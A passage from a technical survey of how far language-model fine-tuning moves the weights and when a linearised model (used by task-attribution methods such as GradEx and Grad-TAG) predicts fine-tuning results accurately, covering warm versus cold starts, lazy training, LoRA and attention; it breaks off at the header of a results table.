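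A norm grows with the square root of the number of entries if their typical size stays the same. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-16 correction has 1/128 as many entries as the matrix. If the entries were the same size, the correction's norm would be about 1/11 of the matrix's, so a movement of 10% of the correction's norm would be about 0.9% of the matrix's. Dividing by the whole model's norm makes the percentage smaller still, because that norm includes embeddings and other layers that have no adapter. For the same reason, the smaller percentages for larger Llama models don't show that their adapters moved less.

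Dividing by the adapter's own norm has a different problem, because the resulting percentage depends partly on how training happened to split the correction between the two factors, $B$ and $A$. The network uses only the product $BA$, so doubling $B$ and halving $A$ leaves every output unchanged but changes the norm of the adapter weights, and with it the relative distance.

The averages also hide variation between subsets. In the Grad-TAG experiments, 6% of the subset models ended more than 10% away from the shared checkpoint. For Alpaca, Li and colleagues tested GradEx's expansion on random subsets of 19 of the 38 tasks. Forward selection starts with single tasks, which differ much more from the full mixture than those random subsets do, so the test didn't cover the subsets used in its first rounds.

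### How far fine-tuning moves weights in general

Work outside attribution gives a better idea of what determines the distance. In *What a Weight Update Buys*, Shiromani (2026) measured how far each training stage moved the weights of published language models, relative to the norm of the whole model at the start of that stage.

Supervised fine-tuning on example answers moved the weights of Olmo-3-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, by 15% to 16%. That is about 60 times the distance in the GradEx experiments, and the two figures use nearly the same denominator. Two late stretches of pretraining moved the weights by 37% and 38%. The later stages of Olmo-3 and three other model families moved the weights by only 0.04% to 0.15%. These stages used reinforcement learning or direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

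The kind of training is only part of the explanation. Shiromani also trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion weights, on one dataset for 600 steps at three learning rates. By the end, the weights had moved this far from the starting model:

| Learning rate | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| $5\times10^{-7}$ | 0.13% | 0.03% |
| $5\times10^{-6}$ | 0.60% | 0.29% |
| $5\times10^{-5}$ | 3.7% | 3.0% |

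Training for 10,000 steps instead of 600 at the middle learning rate raised the distances to 1.7% and 1.1%. Changing only the learning rate can move the distance from 0.13% to 3.7% for the same model and data. The 0.2% in the attribution papers applies to their training recipes, so a developer using another recipe has to measure the distance again.

The number format also affects how far the model moves. Many developers store weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps two or three significant digits, and apply updates directly to the stored values. If an update is too small relative to the weight, rounding cancels it. At the lowest learning rate in the table, 99% of the weights never changed. Keeping a 32-bit copy of the weights during training made the model move between 1.5 and 14 times as far at the two lower rates.

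*Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tunes a Sparse Subnetwork in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning typically leaves 70% or more of the weights unchanged, compared with 5% to 15% for supervised fine-tuning. Rounding of the stored weights probably explains at least some of this sparsity, because essentially every weight moved in Shiromani's short reinforcement-learning runs with a 32-bit copy of the weights.

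The movement is also uneven across the network, and the layers closest to the words can move much further than the model as a whole. *ReDraft, Don't Just Distill* (2026) compares training objectives for models that process both images and text. Supervised fine-tuning moved the weights as a whole by 0.65% of their norm, but moved the output head, the layer that turns internal features into word probabilities, by 1.43% of its own norm. On-policy self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own outputs, moved the weights by 0.41% overall and the output head by 0.37%. *Adapting Large Language Models to Low-Resource Tibetan* (2025) found the largest shifts in the word embeddings and the output head, during both continued pretraining and the fine-tuning that followed.

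Displacements of the same length can change the model's behaviour by very different amounts. Shiromani compared each training displacement with random ones of the same length, using a second-order estimate of the change in the model's next-word probabilities. The pretraining displacements had about the same effect as random ones. Supervised fine-tuning of Olmo-3 had five to six times the effect, and DPO more than 3,000 times. A DPO model whose weights have moved only 0.1% may therefore behave quite differently from its starting point.

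### Warm starts and cold starts

*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two meanings of "the model fine-tuned on $S$", and the distance from the shared checkpoint depends on which one we measure. A warm start takes weights already trained on all the data and continues training them on only $S$. A cold start trains on $S$ from the original starting weights. If the training loss has a single minimum, both end there given enough time. But large networks have many minima, so where training ends depends on where it began.

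For example, suppose a network has two weights, both 0 before fine-tuning. Task A is to bring the first weight to 1, and task B is to bring the second to 1. Training on both tasks together gives the checkpoint $(1,1)$.

A cold start on A alone ends at $(1,0)$. A warm start on A stays at $(1,1)$, because the checkpoint already fits A perfectly and A's data have no effect on the second weight. The warm-started model therefore keeps everything it learned from B, even though its distance of 0 from the checkpoint looks like ideal evidence of locality. If the target task depends on the second weight, the model's performance on it reflects training on both tasks.

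The regression gives the same answer as the warm start. A's residual is 0 at the checkpoint, so the estimated displacement for A is also 0. The network is linear, so the expansion is exact and does not cause the error. Data can change the weights in a way that training on the remaining examples does not reverse, and a regression around the joint checkpoint cannot remove that change.

A developer choosing tasks wants cold-start losses, because the final model is trained from the pretrained weights. GradEx's true losses are also cold-start losses.

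GradEx's distances are harder to interpret because Li and colleagues don't make clear where the fine-tuning runs started. They describe fine-tuning "one LLM" on random subsets and measuring how far it ends from the checkpoint. If the runs started at the checkpoint, the 0.25% figure was measured on different models from the ones whose losses GradEx estimates.

The Grad-TAG paper measures distances by fine-tuning the checkpoint itself, but tests its estimates against models trained separately on each combination of tasks. The branching-network distances are also warm-start distances. So at least two of the four figures in the table do not show how far a cold-start model ends from the shared checkpoint.

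Warm-start distances can also be too large. If joint training stopped before it converged, some of the movement from further training on $S$ would have happened even with no data left out. Bae and colleagues point out that this can account for much of the change after leaving out one example. A useful control would be to continue training the checkpoint on all the tasks for the same number of steps, because none of the movement in that run comes from leaving data out.

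Bae and colleagues compared warm-start and cold-start retraining on small networks. They removed single examples from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and compared influence-function estimates with the actual change in test loss. For a two-layer network, the rank correlation was 0.35 with warm-start retraining and 0.01 with cold-start retraining. For AlexNet, an image classifier, the correlations were 0.58 and −0.08. The warm start gave the higher correlation in four of the five architectures, but even in those four the agreement was modest. The gap between warm and cold starts grew when they removed a larger share of the data, which is a concern for a method that leaves out whole tasks.

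These networks began from random weights and trained for hundreds of epochs. In fine-tuning, a cold start begins from a pretrained model and both kinds of training run are much shorter, so the gap is probably smaller. GradEx's estimates were close to the cold-start losses on average, which is indirect evidence of a smaller gap. A direct test would train both versions of each subset model and report the distance between them.

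### Which weights to expand around

Expanding around the pretrained model removes the mismatch. Every cold-start subset model begins there, so warm and cold starts are the same. In the two-weight example, A's gradient at $(0,0)$ points along the first weight and its residual is 1, so the regression correctly moves to $(1,0)$.

In a later remark in the GradEx paper, Li and colleagues report that many language models don't need the joint training stage before linearisation with low-rank adapters, but they leave the reason as an open question. EnsembleLoRA skips this stage.

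The displacement then has to cover the whole of fine-tuning, which is a drawback only if a joint checkpoint would be nearer. That depends on geometry. Let $a$ be the distance from the pretrained model to the joint checkpoint, $b$ the distance from the pretrained model to a cold-start subset model, and $\varphi$ the angle between the two directions. Then the distance $D$ between the joint checkpoint and the subset model satisfies

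$$D^2=a^2+b^2-2ab\cos\varphi.$$

The subset model is closer to the joint checkpoint than to the pretrained model only if $\cos\varphi>a/(2b)$. When $a=b$, this requires an angle below 60 degrees, and at 90 degrees the subset model is 1.41 times as far from the joint checkpoint as from the pretrained model. Runs that share a starting point and half their data probably move in similar directions, but the published distances aren't enough to calculate the angle.

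The few available figures show no clear gain from joint training. With LoRA, GradEx's average distance from its joint checkpoint was 0.19%. Li and colleagues report 0.12% from the pretrained model for EnsembleLoRA on Llama-3-8B. Both papers divide the distance by the norm of the whole model. The comparison is rough because the datasets and subset sizes differ, but it fits their remark that the joint stage is often unnecessary.

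Using the pretrained model as the anchor has another drawback with standard LoRA. $B$ starts at zero, so changing $A$ alone has no effect on the output, and the recorded gradient for every entry of $A$ is zero. The linearised model can therefore learn only through $B$, with $A$ fixed at its random initial values, whereas real training changes both. A joint checkpoint avoids this because $B$ is no longer zero there.

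### Do the fine-tuned models share a low-loss region?

Researchers who merge models by averaging their weights face a related question: can we draw a straight line between two fine-tuned models without passing through bad ones? For weights $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$, the usual measure is the loss barrier,

$$\max_{0\le\alpha\le1}\Big[L\big(\alpha\theta_A+(1-\alpha)\theta_B\big)-\alpha L(\theta_A)-(1-\alpha)L(\theta_B)\Big].$$

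The barrier is the largest amount by which the loss along the straight line between two models' weights exceeds a linear interpolation between the losses at its ends. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) gives the standard definition that two models are linearly connected when the barrier is zero or negligible.

The measure is a one-sided test of locality. If the network were linear in its weights, its outputs would change at a constant rate along the line between two subset models. Because the usual losses are convex in the output, the loss along that line could then never rise above a linear interpolation between the losses at its ends. A substantial barrier therefore rules out linearity over the region containing the two models. The absence of a barrier is much weaker evidence for linearity, since the outputs may change nonlinearly without raising the loss on the data tested, and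 the models may still be far apart.

Two early results, both from 2020, were encouraging. Frankle and colleagues showed that if two runs share an early phase of training and then see the data in different orders, a straight low-loss path connects the final models. Neyshabur and colleagues reported that models fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights stay close together and in the same basin, a connected region of low loss.

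*System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation* (2026) restates Neyshabur and colleagues' experimental finding as a theorem covering different downstream tasks, and derives from it that any two models fine-tuned from one checkpoint are linearly connected. The derivation assumes that the basin is approximately convex, which comes close to assuming the conclusion. If a connected region is curved, a straight line between two of its points may leave it.

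Language models also provide a counterexample. In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2023), Juneja and colleagues fine-tuned many copies of BERT, an early language model, on the same text-classification data. Some pairs had high loss barriers between them, and the models fell into clusters that were connected internally but not to each other. Different clusters generalised in different ways. Since this happened with identical data, models trained on different subsets can also end in separate basins.

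More recent papers are cautious. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) observes that two networks are typically linearly connected only if they share an early stretch of training or one network's units are rearranged to match the other's. Subset models meet the first condition if pretraining counts as the shared stretch. *Task Vector Descent* (2026) describes large pretrained models as promising for weight averaging, but notes that averaging arbitrary fine-tuned checkpoints may still fail.

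*Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed recent evidence on large models. They moved the weights of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and an eight-billion-parameter Mistral model along random directions and tested the resulting models on general knowledge, mathematics, coding and safety. Performance stayed almost constant up to a certain distance and then collapsed. This region of stable performance, called a basin, was wider in larger models. Along the worst direction they could find, performance collapsed almost at once.

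Fine-tuning directions fell in between. The direction from Qwen2.5-7B to a version fine-tuned by its own developers looked much like a random one, but the direction the model took in one epoch on Alpaca had a narrower basin with steeper sides. Random directions are therefore a poor guide to how far a model can safely move in fine-tuning.

Chen and colleagues find a flat floor in these basins when they mark each generated answer as right or wrong. When they score the models by likelihood instead, the landscape varies smoothly, with no flat region. The subset loss $f(S)$ is normally computed from likelihoods, so two subset models can share a basin and score identically on a benchmark but still have different values of $f(S)$.

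## Why the linear approximation fails as the weights move away

A subset model can end close to the shared checkpoint and still behave differently from what the linearised model predicts. The prediction is accurate only over distances where the network's gradients stay roughly the same, and those distances depend on the network, the direction of movement and the test example.

### The second-order remainder

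To see what the linearised model leaves out, we can follow the network's output along the straight line from the checkpoint to the subset model. Let $z$ be the displacement, and let $\phi(s)=h(x;\theta^\ast+sz)$ be the output a fraction $s$ of the way along. The slope of $\phi$ at the start is $\nabla h(x;\theta^\ast)^\top z$. If it stayed constant, the output would change by exactly that amount, as the linearised model predicts. But the slope changes at the rate $\phi''(s)=z^\top\nabla^2h(x;\theta^\ast+sz)\,z$, where $\nabla^2h$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the output. Integrating twice gives an exact formula:

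$$h(x;\theta^\ast+z)=h(x;\theta^\ast)+\nabla h(x;\theta^\ast)^\top z+\int_0^1(1-s)\,z^\top\nabla^2h(x;\theta^\ast+sz)\,z\,ds.$$

The integral is the remainder, which is the linearised model's error at that displacement. If the curvature is roughly constant along the line, the remainder is approximately $\tfrac12 z^\top\nabla^2h\,z$.

Now write the displacement as a length $\rho$ times a direction. If $a$ is the slope of the output in that direction and $c$ is its curvature, the linear change is $a\rho$ and the remainder is about $\tfrac12c\rho^2$. Their ratio is

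$$\frac{|\text{remainder}|}{|\text{linear change}|}\approx\frac{|c|}{2|a|}\,\rho.$$

The error depends on the size of the curvature $c$ along the displacement relative to the slope $a$. Sharp curvature in directions that training never takes does not add to this error. To keep the remainder below a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the linear change, the distance $\rho$ must be less than $2\varepsilon|a|/|c|$, and no single distance meets that condition for every model.

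In the one-weight example, the test output has slope 1. Suppose it also has curvature 0.4, so that a displacement $z$ changes it by $z+0.2z^2$. The linear approximation omits the $0.2z^2$ term, which is 0.0125 for group A ($z=0.25$), or 5% of the linear change, and 0.2 for group B ($z=-1$), or 20%. The true target losses are 0.0039 for A and 1.00 for B, compared with linear estimates of 0.0025 and 1.44. The estimates still rank the groups correctly because the two groups are so different.

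Depth can greatly shorten the distance over which the linear approximation is accurate. Suppose a network has $k$ layers that each multiply their input by the same weight $\theta$, so that an input of 1 gives an output of $\theta^k$. With two layers, raising $\theta$ by 1% raises the output by 2.01%, compared with a linear prediction of 2%. With 32 layers, the same change raises the output by 37.5%, compared with a linear prediction of 32%. The error grows from 0.5% of the predicted change to 17%. The effect is probably weaker in language models, because each layer adds a correction to its input instead of multiplying it, but a relative distance of 1% can still be negligible in one network and not in another.

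The ratio can also be large because the slope is small. If a test example's gradient is nearly perpendicular to the displacement, the linear change is close to zero, and most of the real change may come from the remainder. We should expect this when the training data and the target task have little in common.

### Endpoint error and solution gap

There are two ways to compare a fine-tuned network with its linearisation, and they can give very different results. Let $\theta_S$ be the weights reached by fine-tuning the network on $S$, and $\bar\theta_S$ the weights reached by training the linearised model $\bar h$ on the same data.

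- The endpoint error is $h(x;\theta_S)-\bar h(x;\theta_S)$. Both models use the weights from real fine-tuning, so this is just the remainder at $\theta_S$.
- The solution gap is $h(x;\theta_S)-\bar h(x;\bar\theta_S)$. Each model uses the weights that its own training found.

The solution gap equals the endpoint error plus $\nabla h(x;\theta^\ast)^\top(\theta_S-\bar\theta_S)$. The second term can be large even when the endpoint error is tiny, because curvature along the training path can lead the network to a different solution from the linearised model's.

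For example, a network might have two weights, $u$ and $v$, both 0 at the checkpoint. On the only training example its output is $u(1+0.1v)$ and the correct value is 1. On the test example its output is $20v$. The gradient of the training output at the checkpoint is $(1,0)$, so training the linearised model moves $u$ to 1 and leaves $v$ at 0. The linearised model therefore predicts no change in the test output.

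In the real network, $v$ starts to affect the training output as soon as $u$ moves away from zero, because the slope with respect to $v$ is $0.1u$. Gradient descent with small steps ends at $u\approx0.995$ and $v\approx0.049$, which raises the test output to 0.99. At those weights, the linearised model gives 0.995 instead of 1 on the training example and matches the network exactly on the test example, so the endpoint error is at most 0.005. However, the solution gap on the test example is 0.99. Comparing the two trained models on the training data would not reveal this gap, since both fit that data exactly.

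The estimator works only when the solution gap is small. Measuring the endpoint error requires $\theta_S$, which the method is meant to avoid computing. The regression approximates $\bar\theta_S$ instead. Zhang and colleagues' version takes its predictions directly from the linearised model, so its error is the solution gap plus whatever the projection and the penalty add. Grad-TAG and GradEx run the real network at the estimated weights, which corrects for curvature between the checkpoint and those weights but not for errors in the weights themselves. In the example, the real network at $(1,0)$ still gives a test output of 0.

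### Wide networks and lazy training

The best-known guarantee of a small solution gap applies to very wide networks. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) showed in *Neural Tangent Kernel* that, for a randomly initialised network, the kernel of output gradients stays fixed during training in the limit of infinite width. *Exact Convergence Rates of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2019) restates the result for feedforward networks trained by gradient descent up to some fixed time, as the width of every layer goes to infinity.

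Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, found that the cause is more general than width. They call training "lazy" when the real network and the linearised model follow nearly the same path until training stops, which implies a small solution gap. Their criterion comes from considering one small step of gradient descent. The step reduces the loss, and it also changes the gradients. Training is lazy if the loss falls substantially before the gradients have changed much. For squared loss this holds when

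$$\kappa=\lVert h(\theta^\ast)-y\rVert\,\frac{\lVert\nabla^2h\rVert}{\lVert\nabla h\rVert^2}$$

is much less than 1. Here $h(\theta^\ast)-y$ is the vector of initial errors on the training data, and the norms of the derivatives are their largest values in any direction.

With a single weight, the linearised model removes a residual $r$ by moving the weight by $r/a$. At that displacement, the ratio of the remainder to the linear change is $|cr|/(2a^2)$, which is half of $\kappa$. For the toy network $\theta^2$ at $\theta^\ast=3$, the slope is $a=6$ and the curvature is $c=2$. If the correct output is 10, then $\kappa=0.056$ and the linear solution overshoots by 2.8% of the intended change. If the correct output is 16, then $\kappa=0.39$ and it overshoots by 19%.

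If the slopes and curvature stay the same, reducing the residual on $S$ reduces $\kappa$ in the same proportion. This is a better reason for joint training than the distances give.

Widening a network reduces $\kappa$ if its outputs are scaled suitably. In a network with one hidden layer of $m$ neurons, the squared slope adds up across neurons but the largest curvature does not, because each neuron curves only in its own weights. Chizat and colleagues show that if the network multiplies the sum of its neurons' outputs by $1/\sqrt m$, then $\kappa$ shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt m$, so a hundred times as many neurons make it ten times smaller. If the multiplier is $1/m$, they don't guarantee that $\kappa$ shrinks, and the neurons can keep moving substantially however many there are. A model of any width also becomes lazy if its output starts at zero and we multiply it by a large enough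 constant.

They also show that, for squared loss, the solution gap is at most about $K^2\kappa$ as a fraction of the initial residual, where $K$ is roughly the number of gradient-descent steps at the largest stable step size. Here $\kappa$ uses upper limits on slope and curvature in a ball around the starting weights. To guarantee a gap below 10% after 100 such steps, $\kappa$ would have to be below 0.00001. A small bound guarantees lazy training, but training can also be lazy when the bound is large.

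Experiments by Chizat and colleagues suggest that networks trained from scratch get much of their performance from non-lazy training. On CIFAR-10, a widened VGG-11 image classifier reached 89.7% test accuracy with ordinary training and 61.7% when they forced it to train lazily. A widened ResNet fell from 91.0% to 56.7%. The lazy networks reached only 61% and 55% accuracy on the training data, which they attribute to gradient descent solving the linearised problem very slowly. Fine-tuning may need much less nonlinear learning, because pretraining has supplied useful features.

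### Language models that already solve the task

Malladi and colleagues extended the infinite-width theory to networks that start from pretrained weights. Their theorem is about prompt-based fine-tuning, which turns a classification task into the fill-in-the-blank problem used in pretraining. To classify a film review, for example, the developer appends "It was" and a blank, and compares the probabilities of "great" and "terrible". The usual alternative is to attach a new output layer, which starts with no information about the task.

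The main condition is that the task is "natural" for the pretrained model, meaning that before any fine-tuning, the derivative of the loss with respect to the output goes to zero on every example as the width grows. For log loss, this derivative is the difference between the predicted probability and the correct answer, so an infinitely wide pretrained model must solve the task perfectly from the prompt alone. A model with a randomly initialised output layer cannot satisfy this condition.

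The theorem also assumes that outputs stay bounded as the width grows, that fine-tuning can still change them, and that the activation function is smooth. For a simplified version of Adam, the fine-tuning learning rate must shrink relative to the pretraining rate, in proportion to the largest initial error. Under these conditions, the network's changes become linear in the limit and its gradients stay fixed.

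This matches the role of the residual in $\kappa$, because a model with little left to learn needs only a small displacement. But it also means the guarantee is strongest when fine-tuning matters least. In the limit the initial errors vanish, and Malladi and colleagues have to divide both sides of the linear approximation by the largest error because both sides would otherwise vanish too.

To test naturalness with little compute, they propose checking whether the initial error falls in a wider model of the same depth. Their measurements compare RoBERTa-base, whose internal vectors have 768 entries, with RoBERTa-large, whose vectors have 1,024. The average error was lower in RoBERTa-large on four of nine tasks, the same on two and higher on three. This is only weak evidence against the condition, because the widths are close together and RoBERTa-large is also twice as deep. Still, we can't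 assume the condition holds for ordinary classification tasks, let alone for open-ended instructions like Alpaca's.

Their analysis of Adam raises a separate difficulty. Early in training, Adam roughly follows only the sign of each gradient entry, so its kernel differs from the ordinary one. Suppose the network is exactly linear and the single training example has gradient $(1,0.1)$ and residual 1. Gradient descent moves the weights by $(0.99,0.10)$, but sign-based steps move them by $(0.91,0.91)$. The output on a test example with gradient $(0,1)$ then changes by 0.10 under gradient descent and by 0.91 under sign-based steps. A regression that mimics gradient descent can therefore be far from Adam's result even when the network has no curvature.

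### A bound for penalised fine-tuning

Rahimi Afzal and colleagues bound the solution gap directly for fine-tuning with a penalty of strength $\lambda$ on the distance from the starting weights. They build on their bound on how far the weights move, which already uses the slope limit $\mathrm{Lip}(f)$ and the initial residual, written $R$ here. The new quantity is $\mathrm{Lip}(\nabla f)$, the largest rate at which the gradients change. Their Theorem 3 states that after training for a time $t$,

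$$\lVert f_t-\bar f_t\rVert\le b\left(t-\frac{1-e^{-\lambda t}}{\lambda}\right),\qquad b=2\,\mathrm{Lip}(f)^2R\left(\frac{4}{\lambda}\,\mathrm{Lip}(\nabla f)\,R+1\right),$$

where $f_t$ and $\bar f_t$ are the outputs of the real and linearised models on the training data. The proof assumes squared loss, gradient descent with infinitesimally small steps, and limits on slope and curvature that hold throughout a ball of radius $r$ around the start.

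Theorem 4 gives the conditions for staying in that ball. If the penalty is at least $\lambda_0=2R\,\mathrm{Lip}(f)/r$, the weights never leave it. With a weaker penalty, the guarantee lasts only until

$$t=\frac1\lambda\ln\frac{1}{1-\lambda/\lambda_0}.$$

A larger residual or a smaller smooth region therefore calls for a stronger penalty.

The bound does not vanish even if the network is exactly linear, because $b$ includes a "+1". The term comes from the theorem's comparison of a penalised network with an unpenalised linear model. The penalty limits how closely the network fits the data, while the linear model continues towards a perfect fit. Part of the bound therefore measures the effect of the penalty rather than curvature.

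The theorem requires a positive $\lambda$, and Rahimi Afzal and colleagues stress that their analysis does not cover fine-tuning without the penalty. Still, letting $\lambda$ shrink to zero in the formula gives $4\,\mathrm{Lip}(f)^2\,\mathrm{Lip}(\nabla f)\,R^2t^2$. This limit grows with the square of the training time, like Chizat and colleagues' bound. With a positive penalty, the bound eventually grows linearly.

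Both versions soon become uninformative. Training never raises either model's residual above $R$, so their outputs are at most $2R$ apart for any network. Once the penalty has taken effect, the bound rises by at least $2\,\mathrm{Lip}(f)^2R$ per unit of time, so it exceeds $2R$ within another $1/\mathrm{Lip}(f)^2$ units of time. That is about one gradient-descent step at the largest stable step size. The theorem identifies the factors that matter, but a developer can't use it to certify a fine-tuning run of several hundred steps.

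It also applies only to the training data. In the example with weights $u$ and $v$, the gap is zero on the training data but 0.99 on the test example.

Rahimi Afzal and colleagues try to check the smoothness assumption on RoBERTa-base by sampling weights at increasing distances from the starting weights. Their estimate rises by less than 2% over the range they tested. However, they measure how fast the output changes between inputs, while the theorem requires how fast it changes with the weights. They also don't measure how fast the gradients change.

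### Features that change during training

The linearised model's features are the gradients at the checkpoint, and training can only recombine them, whereas training a real network also changes the features. In a network with one hidden layer and output $\sum_j a_j\max(b_j\cdot x,0)$, the gradient with respect to $a_j$ is the activation of neuron $j$, which depends on $b_j$. As training changes the direction of $b_j$, the neuron responds to different inputs. If it stops responding to $x$, the gradients with respect to $a_j$ and $b_j$ on $x$ become zero.

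Chizat and colleagues show the effect by training such a network to match the outputs of another with three hidden neurons. When the initial weights were small, the neurons turned until they lined up with those three. When the initial weights were large, training was lazy, meaning that the network fitted the examples while its neurons barely moved. It also did worse on new inputs than the network with small initial weights, because its neurons had not lined up with the other network's three.

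The estimates are therefore likely to be least reliable for data that teach the model something its current features can't express. A developer comparing two sets of English grammar exercises may be able to rely on them. But if one set is in a language the model barely knows, that set may help mainly by teaching the model new features, and a regression on the checkpoint's gradients would tend to miss that benefit.

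### Large learning rates and sharp minima

The theorems about gradient descent assume very small steps. With larger steps, the real network and the linearised model can behave differently even when the checkpoint is already almost perfect.

Suppose a network with weights $u$ and $v$ outputs $uv$, the correct value is 1, and the loss is half the squared error. At the checkpoint, $u=5$ and $v=0.21$, so the output is 1.05. With a small learning rate, training corrects this by moving the weights by about 0.01. The curvature of the loss at the checkpoint is about 25, and gradient descent is stable only when the learning rate is below 2 divided by the curvature, or 0.08. At a learning rate of 0.1, the linearised model's error grows by half at every step, without limit. The real network's error also grows at first, but the large swings reduce $u$, which lowers the curvature. After about 20 steps,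 the weights settle near $u=3.57$, $v=0.28$, which is 1.4 from the checkpoint instead of 0.01.

The regression never sees the learning rate. If it solves the linearised problem exactly, it gives the displacement of 0.01 in both cases.

Malladi and colleagues found that regression on the kernel did about as well as fine-tuning on AG News, a task of sorting news articles by topic, so a nearly linear solution exists. But fine-tuning with Adam did not behave linearly. They suspect the cause was the learning rate, which they had chosen for the best performance, and suggest that a much smaller one would have solved the task while keeping the training close to linear.

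The word "sharp" can mislead here, because it describes the loss and not the output. For half the squared error on one example, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss is

$$\nabla h\,\nabla h^\top+(h-y)\,\nabla^2h.$$

A sharp minimum is not in itself evidence of nonlinearity. Near a good fit, the residual $h-y$ is small, so the sharpness mostly reflects steep slopes, which make $\kappa$ smaller. Even an exactly linear network has a very sharp minimum if its slope is 100.

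High curvature lowers the largest stable learning rate, as in the example above, and magnifies errors in the estimated weights. If the target loss has curvature 1 around its minimum, an error of 0.1 in the weights raises the loss by 0.005. With curvature 25, the same error raises it by 0.125. Chen and colleagues found that fine-tuning on Alpaca moves a model in an unusually narrow direction, which suggests that high curvature could matter for language models too.

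### The product in LoRA

LoRA adds a source of curvature of its own. Suppose the adapter's factors are $B_0$ and $A_0$ at the checkpoint and training changes them by $\Delta B$ and $\Delta A$. Then

$$(B_0+\Delta B)(A_0+\Delta A)=B_0A_0+\Delta B\,A_0+B_0\,\Delta A+\Delta B\,\Delta A.$$

The linearised model leaves out the last term. Even if the rest of the network were exactly linear in its weight matrices, LoRA would make it nonlinear in the weights that training adjusts.

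At the pretrained model, $B_0=0$, so the change in the weight matrix is $\Delta B\,A_0 + \Delta B\,\Delta A$. The linearised model can move only $B$, so it includes only the first term. Its correction can therefore respond only to the input directions set by the random matrix $A_0$, which for a rank-16 adapter on a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix is 16 directions out of 4,096. Real training also moves $A$, so it can change which directions the adapter responds to.

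The term the linearised model drops is roughly $\lVert\Delta A\rVert/\lVert A_0\rVert$ times the size of the term it keeps. If $A$ moves by 10% of its norm, the error in the correction is around 10%, even though the same movement may be a tiny fraction of the whole model's norm. The published distance of about 0.1% from the pretrained model is therefore not enough to judge whether the product is nearly linear. Researchers would need to report how far $A$ moved relative to its starting value.

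With plain gradient descent, $A$ changes slowly at first because its gradient is proportional to $B$, which is still small. AdamW removes most of this delay because it takes nearly full-length steps even when gradients are small. The example with weights $u$ and $v$ has the same structure, where $u$ corresponds to $B$ and $1+0.1v$ corresponds to $A$.

Malladi and colleagues prove a more favourable result. If full fine-tuning with gradient descent is nearly linear, then LoRA fine-tuning is too, and with a high enough rank the two have almost the same kernel. The random $A_0$ acts as a random projection of the gradients, like the projection used to shorten them for the regression. For a single matrix, rank 16 gives an error of about 25%, though errors from different matrices should partly cancel. But near-linear training is a premise of the theorem, so the theorem can't be used to show that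 a given LoRA run was nearly linear.

Expanding around a jointly trained checkpoint lets both factors move but still omits the term $\Delta B\,\Delta A$. The linearised model also depends on how training happened to split the adapter between its factors. Doubling $B_0$ and halving $A_0$ doubles the gradient with respect to $A$ and halves the gradient with respect to $B$, so the regression can find a different solution even though the network is effectively the same.

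### A negative result for attention

Attention, which a language model uses to combine information from different words, may be another obstacle to linearisation. Minoza, Medina and Ibañez (2026) argue in *Linearized Attention Cannot Enter the Kernel Regime at Any Practical Width* that networks with a simplified form of attention never come close to their infinite-width limit, and that this undermines attribution methods such as TRAK. If the claim held for language models, it would be a serious objection to linearisation in general.

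Their attention step replaces a matrix $X$, whose rows are the training inputs, with $XX^\top X$, so each input becomes a sum of all the training inputs, weighted by similarity. The result goes into an ordinary two-layer network, which contains all the trained parameters. The inputs are images from CIFAR-10 and MNIST, and the attention runs across the whole training set instead of across the words of a text.

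Let $G=XX^\top$ be the matrix of inner products between inputs, and let $\kappa_G$ be its condition number, the ratio of its largest to its smallest positive eigenvalue. The simplified attention turns $G$ into exactly $G^3$, which cubes the condition number. For MNIST, this raises it from about 1,200 to 1.7 billion. Minoza and colleagues derive from this a required width of order $\kappa_G^6\,n\log n$, where $n$ is the number of images. That exceeds $10^{24}$ neurons for MNIST and $10^{29}$ for CIFAR-10.

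The proof shows only that such widths are sufficient. It puts an upper limit on the difference between the finite and infinite networks' kernels, then derives a width that makes this limit small. A narrower network could also be close to its infinite-width kernel. For the plain network without attention, one remark in the paper gives a width of order $\kappa_G^2\,n\log n$, which is about $10^{12}$ for MNIST. Minoza and colleagues nonetheless describe that network as converging in experiments with at most 4,096 neurons.

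Those experiments provide some evidence for their view. As the width grew from 16 to 4,096, the distance between the trained attention network's outputs and the infinite-width prediction rose from 10 to 43 on MNIST and from 4 to 13 on CIFAR-10. The plain network's distance fell from 45 to 39 on MNIST and from 246 to 57 on CIFAR-10. But when they compared the kernels ignoring their overall size, the attention network's kernel moved closer to its limit as the width grew.

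They also extend the width formula to attention with the query, key and value matrices that real models train, but analyse those matrices at their initial values. Language models start fine-tuning from pretrained matrices, and their inputs are sequences of words.

More fundamentally, the estimator records the actual network's gradients at the checkpoint and relies on their staying nearly constant during fine-tuning, so it doesn't need the infinite-width limit. A network's kernel can be far from that limit and still barely change over a short run. Minoza and colleagues' theorem compares kernels before training starts, so it has no direct bearing on how much they change afterwards.

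## Linearisation error measured in language models

Four of the papers on linearised estimation measure the endpoint error directly, by fine-tuning a model on a subset $S$ and evaluating the linearised model $\bar h$ at the weights $\theta_S$ that it reaches. All four then divide the squared error by the squared output of the fine-tuned model:

$$R=\frac{\left(h(x;\theta_S)-\bar h(x;\theta_S)\right)^2}{h(x;\theta_S)^2}.$$

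This is the relative squared residual. Squaring makes small errors look smaller than they are. An $R$ of 0.0001 means the linearised model is off by 1% of the output, and an $R$ of 0.01 means it is off by 10%. In these papers, an approximation error "less than 1%" means $R$ is below 0.01.

### Twelve models close to the checkpoint

The GradEx paper by Li and colleagues has the widest survey, covering twelve models from Pythia-70M to Llama-3-8B. They fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa on random sets of three tasks from GLUE, a benchmark of nine language-understanding tasks, and the other ten models on random sets of 19 Alpaca tasks. Each figure is an average over 50 sets. The table shows seven of the models, with $R$ in units of 0.0001 and distances as percentages of the norm of all the weights in the shared checkpoint.

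| Model | 0.05% | 0.10% | 0.15% | 0.20% | 0.25% | Overall rise |
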